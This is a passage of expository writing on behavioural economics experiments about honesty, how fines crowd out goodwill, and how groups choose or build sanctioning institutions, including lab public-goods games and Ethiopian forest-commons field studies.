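In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz (2016) looked for effects of a whole society's institutions. They had 2,568 young people in 23 countries roll a die in private and report the result. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, and a 6 earned nothing. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but a group's earnings would average about 2.5 units if everyone reported honestly and 5 if everyone reported the most profitable number.

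Gächter and Schulz compared these reports with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in each country. Participants claimed about 3.2 units on average in countries where such violations were less common and about 3.5 where they were more common. Many people in both kinds of country bent the truth without claiming the maximum. Participants rolled a second time to check the die. If everyone had reported the better of the two rolls, the average would have been 3.47.

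The index described the countries in 2003, when most participants were still children, so the participants could not have caused the corruption. Gächter and Schulz concluded that weak institutions and widespread rule-breaking probably make individuals less honest. But dishonesty could still have led to corruption, because the participants' parents and grandparents may also have been less honest, tolerated corrupt governments and passed on their habits. Poverty or strong family loyalties could also lead to both corruption and dishonesty.

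Tabellini cites evidence that second-generation Americans are more trusting if their families came from countries that had better political institutions more than a century ago. If these Americans all live under similar institutions, their own surroundings cannot explain the difference, so their families probably passed on something that affects trust. But trusting people may have built the better institutions in the first place.

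### When enforcement crowds out goodwill

The best-known example of crowding out comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to wait with them. When six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

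Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had come to see lateness as a service they could buy instead of an imposition on the teacher. Crowding out is most harmful when enforcement is too weak to replace the goodwill it removes. In the four-player game, for example, a player who would feel guilt equivalent to losing 13 tokens contributes without a fine, because free riding would save her only 12. If a fine of 5 tokens removes her guilt, she stops contributing. A fine of 13 would get her to contribute again, but her cooperation would then depend on the fine.

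The Kuba Kingdom provides evidence over a much longer period. King Shyaam founded it in the early seventeenth century, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It had an unwritten constitution, courts with juries, a police force and taxes, while neighbouring peoples lived in independent villages and small chiefdoms. In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (2017), Sara Lowes, Nathan Nunn and two colleagues tested whether these institutions had a lasting effect on the descendants of the kingdom's people.

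"The Evolution of Culture and Institutions: Evidence from the Kuba Kingdom" compares people of Kuba descent with people from neighbouring groups, some of whom traced their origins to the same legendary ancestor as the Kuba. All of them lived in Kananga, a city outside the old kingdom. In one task, participants divided money between themselves and someone else according to the roll of a die that only they could see. Kuba descendants broke the rules in their own favour more often. They were also more likely to steal in another task.

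Lowes and colleagues explain this much as Tabellini explains the effects of local enforcement. If courts and police make people behave well, parents have less reason to teach their children to follow rules for their own sake. After colonial rule weakened the kingdom's institutions, its people had less self-restraint than their neighbours, who had continued to need it.

The common origins and shared city make this a better comparison than one between whole countries, but Shyaam did not choose his subjects at random. People who were harder to govern may have needed a stronger state to begin with. The kingdom also collected taxes and demanded obedience, so its subjects may have learned to evade rules, not just to rely on others to enforce them. Either way, the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that strong institutions always make people more cooperative.

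The Kuba study also complicates the favourable laboratory results. Stagnaro and colleagues observed people soon after they experienced good enforcement, when a habit of generosity could carry over directly, whereas the Kuba study concerns what parents taught over many generations. The same court could encourage good habits among the people who use it and still lead them to spend less time teaching their children to be honest when no court would punish dishonesty.

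## Experiments in which groups build their own institutions

A court can change people's habits only after someone has set it up, and historical records rarely show how people came to do that. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of experimental research, notes that it is very hard to tell why one real institution succeeds and another fails. The society, the institution, the way people introduced it and the problem it addresses may all matter at once. In a laboratory, researchers can give many groups the same opportunity to create an institution and see which groups take it.

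### Distrustful people who paid for penalties

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi reported one of the first such experiments in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986). Forty-eight groups of four people played a public goods game, and in some groups the players could pay into a punishment fund. The more they paid, the more money the group's lowest contributor lost. Yamagishi also used a questionnaire to measure how much participants trusted people in general.

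Distrustful players contributed less than trusting ones when there was no fund for penalties. When there was one, they paid more into it than trusting players did, and strong penalties raised their contributions to the public good. Yamagishi argued that people who want everyone to cooperate, but don't expect it to happen voluntarily, have the most reason to support penalties.

Suppose a player in the four-player game would contribute if she were sure that the other three would. She ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes and 20 if nobody does. A fund that guarantees contributions is therefore worth 12 tokens to her times the chance that cooperation would otherwise fail. If she puts that chance at 20 per cent, the fund is worth 2.4 tokens, less than the 4 she would have to pay. If she puts it at 80 per cent, the fund is worth 9.6 tokens.

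Yamagishi's finding counts against the view that people must trust one another before they will support an institution. But his players had no reason to distrust the fund, which took money from the right person every time and could not be embezzled. A villager who thinks most people are dishonest will probably distrust a hired guard too. The fund was also easy to start, because even a small payment produced some penalty, whereas a village must raise a guard's full wage before it can hire one.

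### Moving to a community with sanctions

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had 84 people play 30 rounds in groups of 12. In each round, participants chose one of two communities and then decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into its pot. The pot grew by 60 per cent, and the community's members then shared it equally.

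Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In one community, members could use these tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the person punished. If nobody used sanctions, each member earned 52 tokens when everyone in the community contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The table compares their results with the original ones. The last three columns give averages for the final round.

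| Laboratory | Chose sanctions in the first round | Chose sanctions in the last round | Contribution with sanctions | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 37% | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
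| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |

The results met all the criteria for a successful replication in five of the seven laboratories. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, people in the community with sanctions did not earn significantly more in the last round. More than half of the participants in every new laboratory chose sanctions from the start, which casts doubt on the part of the original story in which people had to overcome an initial dislike of sanctions.

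Gürerk's doctoral thesis, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007), explains how the community with sanctions grew. People strongly inclined to cooperate contributed a lot and punished free riders harshly. At first this left the community poorer. In the original experiment, its members earned 39.2 tokens in the first round, compared with 44.3 in the other community. But punished players began to contribute more, and after about five rounds the community with sanctions was richer and attracted others. In Valencia this took about ten rounds.

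Second-order free riding, in which people contribute but leave the punishing to others, did little harm. Lo Iacono and colleagues found that only about 16 to 30 per cent of high contributors punished low ones, depending on the laboratory. The punishers' disadvantage disappeared once nearly everyone contributed.

The founders were anonymous strangers, so they did not need a shared identity. But those who chose sanctions in the first round of the original experiment contributed 13.0 tokens on average, compared with 7.2 in the other community. So the institution began with unusually cooperative people, and it later changed the behaviour of less cooperative ones. The cooperative founders could find each other easily because the experimenters had already created a community for them to join.

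Gürerk also tested the effect of telling participants how earlier groups had fared. Participants who were told were less reluctant to join a community with punishment, reached full cooperation sooner and punished less along the way. Founding an institution is therefore probably easier when the founder can point to one that works in a neighbouring village.

### Joining an institution that binds only its members

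People in the community without sanctions got nothing from the other community's pot, but a flood wall also protects households that refuse to help build it. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied institutions that outsiders can exploit in this way. Fixed groups of four played 20 rounds. One version of the experiment had the same payoffs as the four-player game.

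In each round, players first said whether they would join an organisation that obliged its members to contribute everything. Those willing to join then had to agree unanimously to set it up, and they shared a cost of 2 tokens. The table shows what players earn if outsiders contribute nothing.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| Two | 15 | 36 |
| Three | 23.3 | 44 |
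| Four | 31.5 | – |

Three players gain by forming an organisation even if the fourth stays out. If players cared only about their own earnings, three-member organisations would be the most likely to last, as with the three payers and one free rider in the punishment fund. But when exactly three players volunteered, they formed the organisation only 23 per cent of the time. When all four volunteered, they formed it 69 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent in the last five rounds. Of the 95 organisations in this version, 79 included all four players.

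Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unfair outcomes. In the model they use, a player's satisfaction falls with the average amount by which the others earn more than she does. A member of a three-person organisation earns 20.7 tokens less than the outsider and the same as the other two members, so the average gap is 6.9. The organisation raises her earnings by only 3.3 tokens, so she will reject it if each token of that gap bothers her as much as losing about half a token. But players may also have refused strategically, hoping that the outsider, whom they would meet again, would join next time.

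Players formed an organisation in 43 per cent of rounds, and more often as the experiment went on. On average they contributed 10.6 tokens, compared with 5.0 in groups without the option. In a second version, each token in the pot returned 0.65 tokens to every player instead of 0.4. Players then formed an organisation in 61 per cent of the rounds in which somebody volunteered, but average contributions were not significantly higher than in groups without the option. When players in this version failed to form an organisation, they contributed 8.5 tokens, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option. The evidence for this difference is weak, but it suggests that a failed attempt to found an institution can damage goodwill.

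Models that consider only earnings miss an obstacle. When a fund needs three of four people to pay, each of the three gains by supporting it, but they may refuse if the fourth would benefit without paying. Their refusal can persuade the fourth to join, but in a town of a thousand households somebody will almost always stay out, so people who insisted on full membership would never start a fund.

### Fining people who do not pay

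In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) studied a fund that could fine people outside it without having to persuade them to join. They put 100 people into groups of five to test Sigmund and colleagues' model of peer and pool punishment in an optional game. In each round, players could sit out the game and earn 40 cents, or play and decide whether to put 50 cents into a pot that was multiplied by 3.1.

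After learning what people had contributed, players could pay 50 cents to take 1 euro from someone. They could also pay 50 cents in advance for a "police", which took 1 euro from every offender for each person who had paid. For the first ten rounds of the main game, only people who did not contribute to the pot counted as offenders. After that, peers and the police could also fine contributors who had not helped to punish.

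Eight groups had both kinds of punishment available. Once second-order free riders faced fines, most players paid for the police in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, and no more than two players used peer punishment in any round. In the six groups with only the police, payments also rose sharply after the change, but average earnings fell by about a third.

Everyone keeps paying for the police because, as long as others pay, a player who doesn't loses more than she saves. If four players pay, a fifth who contributes to the pot but doesn't pay for the police saves 50 cents and loses 4 euros. Even if only one other player pays, she loses 1 euro. Each player therefore earns only 55 cents, compared with 1.05 euros if they all contributed without police.

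The model had predicted that the police would be popular and that earnings would be lower. It also predicted that most players would use peer punishment when no police was available, but they did so in only 27 per cent of the later rounds, since there were few defectors to punish. Traulsen and colleagues conclude that the players built the police democratically. The players did decide whether to pay for it, but the experimenters gave it the right to fine people who had never agreed to support it.

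### Voting for stronger rules

In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) tested whether groups would vote to make an institution more powerful, and whether this depended on who was in the group. They recruited 116 students in Sweden, who first played four rounds of an ordinary public goods game. Each player had 10 tokens, and each token put in the pot returned half a token to each of the four group members.

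In each of the ten sessions, they then put the four lowest contributors in one group and the four highest in another, without telling the participants why. The low contributors had put in 3.3 tokens on average and the high contributors 8.7. The "hard problem" of the title is getting a group of only low contributors to cooperate.

The new groups played under an institution based on Ostrom's principles. It set a minimum contribution, and a player could spend 1 token to check another member chosen at random. If that member had contributed less than the minimum, he paid a fine and the inspector received 3 tokens from the pot.

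For 16 rounds, the groups voted after every second round on whether to raise or lower the minimum contribution and the fine by 1 token. The minimum started at 1 and the fine at 2. Every group then played, in random order, four rounds under these weak starting rules and four under strong rules, with a minimum of 9 and a fine of 10. Finally, they played four rounds with no rules. The table shows averages for the last round under each set of rules.

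| Rules | Contribution, low contributors | Contribution, high contributors | Earnings, low contributors | Earnings, high contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by vote | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 16.8 |
| Weak, imposed | 1.9 | 3.9 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| Strong, imposed | 7.7 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| None | 2.0 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 15.5 |

Strong imposed rules eliminated the difference between the groups of high contributors and the groups of low contributors. Compared with weak rules, they raised the low contributors' earnings by 5.5 tokens and the high contributors' by 3.4. But when the groups could vote, the high contributors raised the fine to 7.4 on average and the low contributors only to 4.0. The high contributors ended with the higher fine in nine of the ten sessions, and the fines were equal in the tenth. The high contributors earned almost as much under the rules they chose as under the strong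 imposed rules, while the low contributors earned 3.6 tokens a round less under their own rules.

The groups differed less over the minimum contribution, which reached 6.0 among low contributors and 7.2 among high contributors. The low contributors were therefore willing to require fairly large contributions from each other, but not to set a large fine for failing to make them. A player who contributes 6 tokens loses 3, because half comes back to her. By the formulas in the paper, a fine of 4 makes contributing worthwhile only if her chance of being inspected is above 63 per cent. The low contributors inspected about 62 per cent of the time in the last round, so free riding was still roughly as profitable as contributing.

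### Why low contributors kept fines small

Voting used up no tokens, so Bates's free-rider problem cannot explain these results. A selfish player who expected everyone to respond rationally would have voted for stronger rules every time. Eriksson and Strimling suggest that people who tend to contribute little are reluctant to make their own habits punishable and do not fully anticipate how a higher fine would change everyone's behaviour. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who contributed less than average were less likely to vote to let others punish low contributors.

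This seems to conflict with Yamagishi's finding that distrustful players contributed little but supported penalties. One explanation is that he selected people by what they expected of others, while Eriksson and Strimling selected them by what they did. Someone who wants to cooperate but fears exploitation may welcome a fine, whereas someone who prefers to keep her money may not. Yamagishi's penalty also fell only on the lowest contributor, so a player could avoid it by contributing a little more than someone else.

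Inexperience may also be part of the explanation, since all the groups voted before any of them had played under strong rules. Low contributors might have voted differently if they had just earned 16.9 tokens a round, especially since Gürerk's participants became less reluctant when they learned about earlier results. The voting procedure may also have magnified small differences in opinion. A group raised the fine only if that option got more votes than either alternative, so two members who wanted no change could block two who wanted an increase.

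Even the low contributors gave more than twice as much under their own rules as they later did with no rules, although a decline in contributions over the course of the experiment could account for some of the difference.

Even the imposed institution depended on voluntary inspections. Under strong rules, only 14 per cent of players contributed too little, but players paid for inspections 56 per cent of the time. With so few offenders, an inspector could expect to get back only about 0.3 tokens for each token she spent. The theory predicts that if players had inspected only when it was profitable, 44 per cent would have contributed nothing and average earnings would have been 12.7 tokens instead of about 17.

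Inspecting was therefore mostly second-order cooperation, and low contributors did nearly as much of it as high contributors. People who keep their money in a social dilemma may still be willing to enforce a rule once it exists. But good enforcement did not make them cooperate by habit, since they contributed very little after the rules ended.

### When voting helps

Voting had better results in other experiments. *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate* compared rules that groups had voted for with rules that the experimenters imposed. Cooperation was highest when people had voted and the rule was enforced, and this cooperation continued after enforcement stopped. Cooperation was lowest when the experimenters imposed the rule and enforced it. Participants who had both a vote and enforcement considered the procedure fairer and felt closer to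 one another.

The low contributors in Eriksson and Strimling's study, by contrast, did best under imposed enforcement. Both results make sense if voting makes people more willing to accept a good rule but only helps groups that can agree on one, which a group of free riders may never do.

In *Cooperating with the future*, groups of five people took units from a common resource, which remained for later players only if the group left enough. Suppose the resource survives if they take at most 50 units in total, and three people want 10 each while two want 20 each. Without a vote, they take 70 and destroy the resource. If they vote and the middle choice binds everyone, each takes 10 and the resource survives. But if three of the five want 20, the same vote makes everyone take 20, and the resource is destroyed. Voting protected the resource in the experiment because most people were willing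 to show restraint, and it worked only when the result bound everyone.

### What the experimenter supplies

Ramalingam et al. (2014), in *An individualistic approach to institution formation*, object that studies of how people create one institution often assume another already exists. In the main experiments described here, too, players had to solve only part of the problem of creating an institution.

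| Experiment | What players decided | What the experimenters supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Yamagishi | How much to pay for penalties | A fund that penalised the right person |
| Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach | Which community to join | Two ready-made communities, with free movement between them |
| Kosfeld and colleagues | Whether to join and set up an organisation | Contributions that members could not withhold |
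| Traulsen and colleagues | Whether to pay for the police | The power to fine non-payers |
| Eriksson and Strimling | The minimum contribution and the fine | Binding votes and automatic fines |

The experimenters also guaranteed that penalties were applied honestly, so nobody could buy protection as players did in Muthukrishna and colleagues' bribery game. Kosfeld and colleagues relaxed one assumption in an extra version with 52 participants, in which members could break their promise to contribute but faced an effective fine that was still automatic. The players learned more slowly, but the results were otherwise similar.

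Real founders also have to provide their own accurate information. Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017) let players vote between peer punishment and central punishment, and in some versions each contribution had a 10 per cent chance of being shown incorrectly. Players strongly preferred whichever system had the more accurate information. Errors reduced the popularity of peer punishment more than that of central punishment, which may be one reason people in complex societies rely more on central authorities.

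Because the experimenters supplied so much, a success in the laboratory is weaker evidence about whether people can found an institution than a failure is. The strangers who joined a community with sanctions might never have managed to create one. But Eriksson and Strimling's low contributors chose weak fines even though voting was free, the rules were simple and enforcement was reliable. Similar people outside the laboratory would usually face more obstacles.

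Laboratory experiments also remove some conditions that could help groups build institutions. Players in that experiment sat in separate cubicles and never saw each other. They could not discuss the fine, choose a leader or appeal to a shared past. Conversation improves cooperation in other experiments, so it might also have persuaded some low contributors to vote for a higher fine.

### Forest groups in Ethiopia

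In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied similar questions in the field, among 49 groups in Ethiopia that managed their own sections of forest. They used an experiment to identify *conditional cooperators*, people who contribute more when others do. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and conditional cooperators spent more time patrolling. Unlike in the laboratory, patrols took hours that people could have spent on their farms.

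The study supports the view that institutions work better among people already inclined to cooperate. But successful management may also have made people more cooperative.

A later study by Rustagi, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, found the benefits only among broadleaf trees, especially the species that cattle eat most. Cattle eat young broadleaf trees but avoid conifers. If the successful groups had simply had better soil, their conifers should have done better as well. Rustagi concludes that groups need both formal rules and civic-minded members, who enforce the rules and so make others more confident that their neighbours will cooperate.

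In *When needs change norms*, Suri, Börner and colleagues (2026) asked 162 Ethiopian farmers to decide how many trees to cut in a simulated community forest. They found that losing income undermined cooperation that rested on social norms.

Keeping leaders honest also has drawbacks that do not arise when a computer collects the fines. *Monitoring and management of common property resources* found that closer monitoring of leaders in Ethiopian forest groups made them work harder but left the groups with less educated and less experienced leaders. This happened only where leaders had other ways to earn a living, and only among those with little desire to serve others. On balance, the groups still benefited economically from the monitoring.
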